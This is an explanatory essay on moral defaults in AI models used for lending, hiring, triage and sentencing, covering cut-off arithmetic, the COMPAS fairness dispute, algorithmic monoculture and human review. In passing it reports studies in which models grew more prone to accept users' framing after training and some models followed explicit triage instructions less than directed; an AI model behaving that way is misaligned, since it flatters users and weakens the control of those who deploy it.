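# AI models in hiring, lending, medical and legal decisions: the risks of a fixed moral default and the case for human review

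## What a moral default is and how it enters a decision about a person

Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use AI models to help decide whom to hire, who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first and which defendants are released before trial. Some models only advise a person, while others decide alone. The philosopher Ruth Chang observes in *Human in the Loop!* that banks' algorithms have for years determined who qualifies for a mortgage. Such decisions rest partly on facts about a person and partly on moral judgments, such as how long a past failure should count against someone or whether hardship excuses it. A moral default is the way a model settles a moral question when nobody has told it how to. One model can handle a great many people's cases, so a single default can affect all of them. Much of the debate is about whether that does harm, and whether a person reviewing the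 model's recommendations would catch it.

In an invented case, a woman in the United States applies for a mortgage. Five years ago she lost her job, fell behind on her mortgage payments and lost her house to foreclosure, the forced sale of a home whose owner has stopped paying. She has worked steadily for the past four years. The lender's model estimates a 15% risk that she will fail to repay the new loan, and the lender refuses her.

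The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes sample refusal letters for such cases. One of them, in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, has a checklist of reasons on which the lender could tick "Foreclosure or repossession". The letter also includes notices of the woman's right to dispute inaccurate information in her credit report and of the federal ban on discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. Nothing in it covers whether a foreclosure after a layoff should count as much as any other. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant.

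Several parts of this refusal are factual: whether the foreclosure happened, when it happened, whether the layoff caused it, and how often people with similar records fail to repay. On the last point, Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, says in its rulebook that a foreclosure or bankruptcy dramatically raises the likelihood that a borrower will later fail to repay (*B3-5.3-07, Significant Derogatory Credit Events*, 2019).

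Other parts are moral, such as whether a foreclosure that followed a layoff should weigh as heavily as one that followed reckless borrowing, and how much risk a lender should carry for an applicant who will probably repay. Fannie Mae has put its answers in writing. A borrower must normally wait seven years after a foreclosure, but only three if she can document extenuating circumstances, with some limits on the new loan. After a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the same exception cuts the wait from four years to two. Five years after her foreclosure, the woman is too early under the ordinary rule but could qualify under the exception.

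Even this exception mixes fact and morality. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.3-08, Extenuating Circumstances for Derogatory Credit* (2014) defines extenuating circumstances as nonrecurring events, beyond the borrower's control, that sharply cut income or raise obligations. Whether the event is likely to recur matters for prediction, because a misfortune unlikely to return is weak evidence about the future. The requirement that it be beyond the borrower's control concerns responsibility, and a lender interested only in forecasts would drop it unless it made the forecasts better.

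In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, the bioethicist Frank DeVita makes the same distinction between a factual and a moral dimension, and doubts that a model can combine the two as a physician does. DeVita takes an example from the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who are more hopeful. They hold that medical compatibility and time on the waiting list are morally relevant to who receives a donated kidney, but race and religion are not. People disagree about whether a history of alcohol abuse or violent crime is relevant. Moral defaults matter most for such disputed features, because a model has to treat them in some way and no treatment is neutral.

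### Moral defaults, discrimination and error

Fannie Mae's waiting periods are a moral policy that people chose and wrote down. If the lender instead relies on a model and gives it no instruction about layoffs, the model will still weigh the foreclosure somehow, and that weighting is its moral default. The "nobody" in the definition covers only the organisation that uses the model and whoever writes its instructions, because the developer's choices in training always shape the result. *CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning in ten language models, presents dilemmas with and without explicit moral instructions to compare the models' default responses with their instructed ones.

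A moral default is a pattern in a model's output, and it need not reflect any value that the model holds. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) checks, as a minimal test, whether a model's choices between moral options could come from any consistent ranking of them. When the researchers pooled a model's responses, as evaluators commonly do, they got an orderly ranking that matched none of the individual sets of choices. An average can therefore suggest that a model has a settled moral view when it does not.

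A default is rigid if it gives the same answer regardless of individual circumstances and shows no doubt where people disagree. For example, a model would be rigid if it held every foreclosure against applicants for seven years, even if a layoff had caused it, and never marked a case as debatable. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models choosing between patients tend to give single, decisive answers, and warns that models that rarely defer may nudge users into deciding where people would hesitate. Decisiveness can also be a by-product of training. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for the quality of its moral arguments. The model then gave verdicts more readily and consistently, but it became worse at identifying the morals of fables and accepted the user's framing more often.

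A moral default reflects a contestable value choice, so it differs from error, which gets a fact wrong, and from discrimination, which puts people at a disadvantage because of their group. The lender makes an error if its records attribute another person's foreclosure to the woman, and it discriminates if it would have accepted a white applicant with the same file. If the file is correct and the lender treats all groups the same way, she may still object that a layoff should not keep her from buying a home for seven years. Neither better data nor equal treatment of groups would answer that objection, because it concerns the value choice itself.

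The remedies differ too. When Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system returns an unfavourable recommendation because of wrong credit data, Fannie Mae tells the lender to have the data corrected and resubmit the file. When extenuating circumstances contributed to the bad credit record, the lender may instead give the file to a human underwriter.

One decision can contain more than one of these faults. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants a model to find good employees and has to define "good". That definition is a value choice. If it counts against people who live far from work, and people with an immigrant background live further away on average, it puts them at a disadvantage as a group.

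### Where a default enters a scoring model

Organisations use two kinds of model in these decisions. A scoring model is a statistical model that turns facts about a person into a number, such as the risk that a borrower will not repay. A language model reads and writes text, and an organisation can give it an application, a case file or a patient's history and ask for a recommendation.

In a scoring model, a moral default can enter through the target, the outcome that the model predicts. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes how practitioners turn a vague goal into a variable that a model can predict, so that an employer's search for good salespeople becomes a forecast of applicants' sales figures. Failure to repay a loan also has to be defined, though it looks like a plain fact. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a public dataset from the US Federal Reserve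 codes it as serious delinquency on at least one credit line within a certain period. This target puts a borrower who stopped paying after a layoff in the same class as one who simply chose to stop, and more data will not undo the choice of target. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) adds that one decision may have many reasonable targets, and that the choice among them can change which individuals succeed.

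A moral default can also enter through the cut-off, the score at which a decision changes from yes to no. Simple arithmetic shows the moral judgment involved. Suppose a lender gains G when a borrower repays and loses L when a borrower does not. If the risk of non-payment is p, the expected profit is (1 − p) × G − p × L. This is above zero when p is below G/(G + L), so a lender that wants only profit approves applicants below that risk and refuses the rest. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank in the same way, with a break-even score above which the bank expects to profit from a loan.

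Suppose G is 4,000 dollars and L is 36,000. The cut-off is then 4,000/40,000, or 10%. The woman's risk is 15%, so a loan to her would lose the lender 2,000 dollars on average, and the lender refuses.

Now suppose that the lender, or a regulator, also counts the benefit to a borrower who repays, and values it at 5,000 dollars. The gain from a sound loan rises to 9,000 dollars, and the cut-off becomes 9,000/45,000, or 20%. The same applicant, with the same 15% risk, now gets the loan. The lender still expects to lose 2,000 dollars on it, and whether it should bear that loss for her benefit is a moral question that a better forecast can't settle.

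Counting the borrower's interests can also favour refusal. Liu, Dean and colleagues stress that failing to repay harms the borrower too, by lowering her credit score. If that harm is worth 27,000 dollars, the total loss on a bad loan rises to 63,000 dollars and the cut-off drops to 9,000/72,000, or 12.5%. The lender then refuses the woman again, this time partly to protect her.

A cut-off based only on profit leaves out the applicant's interests, even though nobody decided that they don't matter. Lenders' records make this omission easy to miss. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes that in lending and hiring nobody observes how rejected applicants would have turned out, and it describes a way of counting costs for such settings that assigns no cost to a rejection. Under that method, turning away a borrower who would have repaid never counts as a mistake.

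One formula can produce different cut-offs for different people. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to credit approval and computes a separate cut-off for each customer, because the costs of a wrong decision vary by customer.

### Where a default enters a language model

A language model may have no written cut-off, yet its recommendations can imply one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) inferred these cut-offs for medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They gave models 1,248 versions of invented cases written by clinicians and asked, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. From the answers, they calculated how much worse each model in effect treated a missed emergency than an unnecessary referral. A model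 that treats a missed emergency as ten times worse, for example, would refer a patient whenever the probability exceeds one in eleven. The lender's 10% cut-off follows from the same formula with a ratio of nine to one.

Across 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the implied ratios ranged widely, from moderate to strong weighting of safety. A hospital could not have guessed in advance which ratio it would get. Explicit instructions moved most models in the intended direction, but some small models barely responded when they ran without step-by-step reasoning, and Claude models moved less than instructed.

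The study also helps distinguish a value choice from an error. An earlier test had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, identified only 48% of emergencies. Yamin and colleagues showed that GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked patients by urgency very well. Telling the model to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral raised the share it caught by roughly 50%. Much of the failure therefore seems to reflect a bad trade-off between harms rather than a lack of medical knowledge. This explanation is incomplete, because the researchers could no longer query ChatGPT Health itself and because the service missed more emergencies than the model's probability estimates would explain.

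A model's moral leanings come partly from training. The model first learns from a large body of text, and developers then train it on example answers and on feedback about which answers are better. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the models used to score answers during this later stage carry over value leanings from the original text. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that example answers set a model's stance on contested topics and that later training on feedback hardly changed it.

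Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on sets of survey answers in which they varied the share of one group's majority view, such as that of one political party, from 0% to 100%. On questions that the training had covered, every training sequence turned a majority in the data into a larger majority in the answers when models answered directly. Asking the models to reason first reduced the effect. Further training on balanced examples could remove a leaning, but balanced training on pairs of better and worse answers left it largely in place. The experiments show how a leaning can grow and persist, but they tested opinion questions rather than decisions about applicants, so they don't show how much it would sway a loan or a job offer.

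The prompt, the text an organisation gives the model with each case, can replace a default or add a new one. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes most of the company's rules for model behaviour as guidelines that users and developers can override. If the prompt doesn't mention hardship, the default stays in place. One prompt in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, simply instructs the model to decide whether to approve a loan. A variant adds that the model should "apply the stated criteria uniformly". *AgentFairBench* includes that sentence as a control, to match another prompt's length, but it amounts to a moral instruction against exceptions.

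Prompts also have unintended effects. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral answers. This kind of variation does not solve the problem of rigidity, because it is unrelated to the person's circumstances.

### Four moral views

People who disagree about the woman's loan often start from different moral views.

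*Maximising benefit* means adding up the gains and losses of everyone affected and choosing the option with the largest expected total. The 20% and 12.5% cut-offs both follow this method and differ only in which gains and losses they include.

*Equal treatment* means applying the same rule to everyone who is alike in the relevant respects. It excludes favours, but people can still disagree about which respects are relevant. One lender might treat all foreclosures alike, while another might treat those that followed a layoff as a separate group.

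*Desert* is the idea that people should get what their conduct merits. By that standard, the cause of the foreclosure matters a great deal. The woman did nothing to deserve a penalty, while someone who stopped paying a mortgage they could afford has a weaker claim to avoid one.

*Priority to the worst off* gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. If the woman is poor and her 5,000 dollars of benefit count double, the cut-off in the second calculation rises from 20% to 14,000/50,000, or 28%. The weighting would also make the harm to her count for more if she failed to repay.

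Scholars of AI ethics once tended to build on a single moral view. Harris and Dubljević (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, trace and favour a shift toward frameworks that combine several. Combining them does not guarantee an answer. Chang argues that in some hard choices the options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Tossing a coin would not be a proper way to settle such a choice, and Chang holds that current AI design does not allow for choices of this kind.

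### Human-in-the-loop review

Human-in-the-loop review requires a person to consider a model's recommendation before it takes effect. A reviewer who departs from the recommendation overrides it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human-in-the-loop" to aviation, where a user must prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise an action; and to machine learning, where people's responses help train the model.

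Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this role a gate, and a loan officer who must sign every refusal is an example. A switch is someone who can step in but whose inaction lets the decision go ahead, such as an officer who watches refusals go out and may stop one. A routine signature passes this test, and Baum and Laux accept that a person who approves everything without judgment is in the loop but provides no oversight. Human-in-the-loop review also requires the reviewer to consider the case.

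A lender might instead monitor its system's decisions in aggregate, for example by comparing refusal rates every three months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as being "over the loop", which suits large volumes but reveals individual harm late. The lender might move the cut-off for later applicants after seeing the figures, but it would already have refused the woman. An appeal would address her own case, but it would also come after the refusal, and she would have to start it herself. She would know from her letter that the foreclosure counted, but not how heavily.

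Lenders can also reserve human judgment for some applicants. The CFPB's commentary describes systems in which lenders approve or refuse some people on the score alone and have a person assess those who fall into a "gray band". If the cut-off is 10% and the band runs from 8% to 12%, an applicant with a 15% risk never reaches a reviewer. The value judgment behind the cut-off therefore also determines which applicants' circumstances a person reviews.

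## Arguments for and against applying one moral standard to everyone

A lender or a court that requires a score to be fair to every group may still have to make a moral judgment, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict and somebody then has to choose between them. The best-known example is a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial scoring model that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend.

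### Conflicting measures of fairness

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire that covers matters such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years, treating any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored above 4. Among people who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the model was biased against black defendants.

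Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a score above 4 meant much the same for both races. ProPublica's own tables support this, showing that 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar defense in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found COMPAS well calibrated by race, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

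The two sides were using different measures, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no realistic model could have satisfied both. The proof rests on an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the share of a group that reoffends, also known as the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
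- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the model labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model labels high risk.

The identity follows from counting. The model correctly labels a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders as high risk, which is p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the model wrongly labels p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group as high risk. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share of the group that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

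In a hypothetical example, predictions of reoffending have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and 30% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
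| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A court could require equal false positive rates, but to lower group A's rate to 17% with the same PPV, the model would have to miss 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. The court could instead require both error rates to match across the groups, but a high-risk label would then mean a 78% chance of reoffending in group A and a 60% chance in group B. A defendant who would not reoffend has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge who wants a label to mean the same thing for everyone will care more about PPV.

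In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable wherever PPV was equal. Chouldechova found a large imbalance even at a cut-off of 7. If a high-risk label added twelve months to a sentence, ProPublica's rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants.

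Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected positive predictive value (PPV) but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. Correcting it does not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as discrimination, which is a value choice.

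In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for risk scores without a cut-off. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a score calibrated within each group must have a different average for the two groups' reoffenders, for their non-reoffenders, or for both. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) goes further and proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair.

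In practice the conflict may be milder. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small gaps between groups and found many models that came close to satisfying several conflicting measures. How close a model can come depends on how much the base rates differ, and those rates can change if people alter their behaviour in response to the model. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), equalising base rates would avoid the statistical conflict, but the underlying trade-off would remain in the incentives that each group faces.

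The philosopher Brian Hedden accepts the mathematics but denies that it makes every score unfair to someone. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he examines eleven statistical criteria and argues that only calibration could be a requirement of fairness. In his example, each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads. In an adapted version, half of the coins in one room land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, while in another room half land heads 60% of the time and half 40%. A model predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%. No forecast could be better or fairer, and both rooms average 50% heads, yet the false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second.

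*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck and three other researchers. We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a model's prediction about a defendant or borrower is based on data about other people. Hedden's example therefore leaves open whether such models must meet the other criteria. Calibration raises a further problem because everyone belongs to several groups. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Among people with high scores, 61% of men and 48% of women reoffended.

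Even if Hedden is right, his argument covers forecasts, which he distinguishes from the decisions people base on them. It might justify the estimate that the woman in the mortgage example has a 15% risk of not repaying, but it can't show that 10% is the right cut-off. Hedden also points out that the impossibility results apply to people's predictions as much as to those of models, so a human reviewer would probably not escape the conflict between measures. That conflict is a reason to choose between the measures openly and defend the choice.

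### Many employers, one model

Some choice is unavoidable, but different organisations could choose differently. Critics of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, worry about the consequences of every organisation making the same choice.

Suppose that three employers each reject 41.8% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three reject 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418, or 7.3%, of the people who apply to them all. If they share one model and one criterion, they all reject the same 41.8%. Systemic rejection, in which every organisation a person applies to rejects them, becomes almost six times as common, although no employer has become stricter. Measured rates in real hiring may differ, because even employers with separate models often want similar people, so their decisions are not fully independent.

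In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) quantify this comparison by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent decisions would produce. A ratio of 1 means no more systemic failure than chance would produce, and the three employers with a shared model have a ratio of 5.7. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a person rejected by every employer suffers a different kind of harm from someone rejected by only some, and may be unable to support a family. They accept that some people deserve rejection everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam.

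Their experiments support part of the worry. Across three datasets, models that shared training data failed the same individuals more often than chance would predict. Results were mixed for models built on one large general-purpose model, and depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Training only a small added component made failures more uniform than retraining the whole model did. Organizations that buy from the same AI company therefore won't necessarily make identical decisions.

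Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) object to the exclusion itself, even if the excluded people have no race, sex or other social category in common. A test for discrimination could therefore miss the problem entirely. In later work Creel adds a contractualist argument that a system is unjust if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. People whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject the system if an inexpensive alternative would reduce such exclusion without simply moving it to others. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

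Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two employers that can each use a private hiring algorithm or a shared one that is somewhat more accurate. Each employer does better by choosing the shared algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both choose it, the average quality of the people they hire can fall, because two independent judgments contain more information than one judgment used twice.

### Replies to the monoculture argument

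Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find most of these objections weak, including some that build on Raghavan's own earlier work. Their main reply is that the example of the three employers rests on an unstated assumption that employers hire far more people when they decide independently than when they share a model. In that example, 92.7% of applicants receive at least one offer when the employers decide independently, and only 58.2% do when they share a model.

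If the number of jobs stays fixed, monoculture changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. Suppose 1,000 people apply to three employers with 200 jobs each. With a shared model, the employers work down one list, and the bottom 400 people get nothing. With independent models, each employer can be more selective, even though many offers go to people who have several and can accept only one. If each employer rejects about 74% of applicants, all three reject about 40% (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74), which again leaves about 400 people without a job.

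Hedden and Raghavan extend this reply to lending, arguing that creditors have roughly a fixed sum to lend. The reply looks weaker in the mortgage example, where the lender refuses everyone above a 10% risk however much money it has left. If every lender used that cut-off and the same model, rejecting the woman would not free up a loan for anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because those fields have a different structure.

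Monoculture might still concentrate exclusion on one race or sex. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs at separate firms, a shared model shuts out a whole group if it ranks every member in the bottom ten. It seems far less likely that 90 separate models would all do so. But separate models can exclude even someone they all rank second, if each firm has a different favourite. Whether monoculture is worse for a group therefore depends on the models. Sharing one guarantees that a group will be shut out if every available model is extremely biased against some group or other. If no model is that biased, sharing one guarantees that no group will be shut out, whereas separate models could still shut one out by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one model determines the outcomes.

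Creel argues that it matters whether a person ever looks at an application. Hedden and Raghavan answer that human attention is worth little to applicants who still don't get the job, especially if they never learn that they received it. They grant that an interview offers practice and that some people may value human consideration for its own sake. They also consider the view that fairness requires giving everyone with some claim to a job some chance of getting it. They reply that candidates' claims differ in strength, and that fairness may only require giving the job to the candidate with the strongest claim.

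The same people might also be excluded year after year. Hedden and Raghavan think this is unlikely with a good model, because it would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. They show that separate models can also exclude the same person repeatedly, even when the rankings change. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B is left out. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is left out again.

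This defence assumes that the shared model responds to changes in an applicant's circumstances, but a rigid default does not respond to the changes that matter here. If every lender's model counts a foreclosure for seven years regardless of its cause, four years of steady work will not help the woman at any of them. Hedden and Raghavan's reply is therefore a better defence of a well-designed monoculture than of a rigid one.

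Their paper also examines two objections about applicants' control over their prospects. The first is that a shared score deprives people of the chance to learn from a rejection and do better elsewhere. In response, they note that a system which rewards sending out more applications tends to favour people who have the means to do so. The second is that a single score encourages people to game it. They reply that applicants can also game separate models, by picking one firm and tailoring everything to its model.

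Hedden and Raghavan find objections about information more persuasive. They simulated the hiring of 1,000 candidates whose true quality the firms could only estimate. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate of the same accuracy. In other simulations, firms learned about candidates by hiring them, and good candidates were more likely to remain undiscovered when firms shared a starting view. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many models into one. A shared model that averaged all the firms' estimates led to better hires than separate models in the first simulation, and combining the firms' initial information led to better hires in the others. They concede that building such a model may be impractical.

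Combining estimates of a candidate's true quality helps because each contains some information and the errors partly cancel out. It is less clear that this works for a moral default. If lenders disagree about whether a layoff excuses a foreclosure, their average answer may be no closer to the truth than any single answer, and it may be a compromise that none of them would defend.

Even if the number of jobs is fixed, people can still object to how they have to reach them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023) draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if those who fail to pass it are almost completely shut out. The paper describes an imaginary society in which only warriors live well and a single contest at age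 sixteen selects them. Even if every child had the same training, those with other talents could object that there was only one way to succeed, and any flaw in the contest would count against the same children everywhere. Several contests would not create more places for warriors, but they would give different kinds of people a way in.

### Disagreement and authority

Informed and well-meaning people disagree about some moral questions, such as how long a foreclosure should count against a loan applicant. The argument from disagreement holds that people who must live with a contested answer deserve some reason to accept it beyond someone else's belief in it. A law, a vote or a contract can provide that reason, but a developer whose training choices happened to produce a particular default has no comparable authority over the applicants it affects, most of whom will never know that a choice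 was made.

One reply is that developers can base a model's behaviour on the views of many people, so that the default is no longer theirs alone. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this only moves the moral choice, because somebody must still decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

The last step can change the outcome, as an invented poll shows. Asked how many years a foreclosure after a layoff should count, 30% of people say two, 25% say four and 45% say seven. The most popular answer is seven years, the median is four and the mean is 4.75. The woman, five years after her foreclosure, would have to wait under the most popular answer but not under the median or the mean. All three reflect what people think, and the poll results can't determine which one to use.

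Another reply is that the lender, not the developer, judges applicants by adopting the model, and a private lender may set its own terms as long as it obeys the law. This argument has some force if the lender has examined and accepted the model's moral default, but less if nobody at the lender knows what the default is. It also assumes that a dissatisfied applicant can go elsewhere, which won't help her if other lenders have adopted the same default. In court, a defendant has no choice of provider at all, and the authority to settle contested questions of punishment belongs to legislatures and judges.

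The argument from moral disagreement is also a problem for those who want human review. A loan officer who overrides the model because of a personal view about layoffs has no more authority over the applicant than the developer had. Moral disagreement is a better reason to have an accountable body set a rule that can be challenged than to leave the decision to whoever reviews the file.

### A right to a human decision

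Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes a different argument, which would apply even if everyone agreed with the model's verdict. It starts from the duties of particular roles. Judges have duties to the defendants in their courtrooms, and doctors to their patients, beyond what they owe to people in general. Part of what they owe is recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. When a decision will change someone's life, Susienka argues, this respect requires a person to take responsibility for the judgment, knowing what it will mean for that individual. A model can't do this, and an official who merely reports its output doesn't, so a defendant sentenced by a model is wronged even if the sentence is correct.

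Susienka thinks the practice also harms the people who hand over their decisions, because they lose the habit of judging. Judges who must apply a harsh law to the person in front of them have to consider whether the law is right. If a model applies it instead, fewer people may consider that question.

The argument depends heavily on the relationship between the decision-maker and the person affected. It fits judges and doctors well, but a mortgage lender has no comparable duty of care toward a stranger who applies for a loan. Susienka says public debate should decide which decisions the right covers, and suggests those that concern liberty, health and relationships. It is doubtful that the woman's mortgage would fall under any of these.

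Susienka also objects that a model judges people by statistics about others, when each person deserves to be judged on their own case. Hertweck answers a similar objection by treating individual judgment as one moral principle among several, which can give way when a prediction from other people's data prevents greater harm. Human experts also rely on earlier cases, so they differ from models partly in degree.

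Susienka doubts that human-in-the-loop review would satisfy the right, even though a person would endorse each decision. Reviewers face pressure to agree with the model, and frequent overrides would undo the efficiency that justified using it. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. On this view, the reviewer has to reach the judgment personally rather than just approve the model's decision.

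The hardest question for the argument is how much respect should matter when a human would make a worse decision than a model. Someone who expects prejudice from local judges might reasonably prefer a model. Susienka would let such people choose one, and accepts that a model may sometimes be the best option overall. The right to a human decision is therefore strong, but other considerations can outweigh it.

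### The case for uniformity

Defenders of a common standard can reply to both arguments that, without one, the woman's application depends on which officer opens it. One officer may accept the layoff as an excuse and another may not, and the same officer may decide differently on a bad day. Two applicants could then get different decisions for reasons unrelated to their conduct. If people deserve respect as equals, this inconsistency also fails to respect them, and nobody with authority has chosen it.

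Human judgment can be biased as well as inconsistent. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which hiring managers overrated attractive candidates and underrated those with non-native accents. In experiments, sympathy for one party has swayed some judges' rulings. Many people share these tendencies, so having different people make decisions does not guarantee different outcomes. But the amount of bias also varies between firms. Bommasani and colleagues report that in a large study of American employers, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected by a biased firm may therefore find a fairer one. A model shared by all firms could remove the bias of the worst ones or spread a single bias to every firm.

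Treating like cases alike rules out arbitrary differences between applicants with the same history, though lenders can still disagree about whether the cause of a foreclosure is part of that history. Defendants before different judges can reasonably expect the same treatment because they live under the same law, but two private lenders can each treat their own customers consistently while applying different standards from each other. A person can accept both the case for consistency, which mostly concerns decisions within one institution, and the objection to monoculture, which concerns a standard that many institutions share.

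Perhaps the best argument for a stated standard is that people can inspect it. Fannie Mae publishes its waiting periods, so a borrower or a regulator can object to the seven years or to the definition of extenuating circumstances. An officer's private sense of who deserves a second chance is much harder to examine. But a language model's default is unwritten too. Researchers can infer it by testing many cases, as Yamin and colleagues did for emergency referrals, though few applicants could do the same. Susienka notes that even if models were published, most people would need someone else to interpret them.

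A uniform standard can also allow exceptions. A lender that wrote down an exception for layoffs and applied it to every applicant who could document one would be as consistent as a lender that refused all such applicants.

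## Experiments comparing models and people on scarce medical treatment

Experiments can test whether a model's moral default is rigid and how much it differs from what people would choose. Most are vignette experiments, which give people or models short invented cases and vary one detail at a time. Many concern scarce medical treatment, where helping one patient means refusing another.

A typical case involves two patients and one donated kidney. The patient who doesn't receive it will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that Patient B smoked, which can damage the kidneys. Patient B stopped after the diagnosis and is unlikely to start again, and both patients have the same prospect of recovery and life expectancy. The respondent can choose Patient A, choose Patient B or let chance decide. A second version differs only in that Patient B had no easy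 way to learn that smoking harms the kidneys. If the answers to the two versions differ, researchers can attribute the difference to what Patient B could have known.

In real medicine, a doctor might count a history of smoking against a patient because it predicts a worse outcome. Here it doesn't, so a preference for Patient A has to rest on a judgement that Patient A deserves treatment more. The principle of equal treatment favours choosing at random. Neither maximising benefit nor giving priority to the worst off provides a clear reason to prefer either patient.

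### Responsibility and the choice of patient

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) put cases like this to 12 language models. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of a case ten times, each time as a separate participant. The researchers adapted their cases and questions from a 2024 study by Lok Chan and three colleagues, which also provided the human answers.

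In one set of cases, the kidney had already gone to Patient A because Patient B drank, used drugs, smoked or ate poorly. Respondents rated Patient B's responsibility on a five-point scale. In another set, they chose who should get the kidney and then rated several statements on a seven-point scale. The table gives average ratings, and higher numbers mean stronger agreement.

| Statement | Scale | People | Models |
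|---|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for the habit | 1–5 | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Patient B is responsible for the kidney failure | 1–5 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Patient B is responsible for missing the transplant | 1–5 | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Deciding by Patient B's habit would be unfair | 1–7 | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Missing the kidney would be Patient B's own fault | 1–7 | 4.84 | 2.90 |

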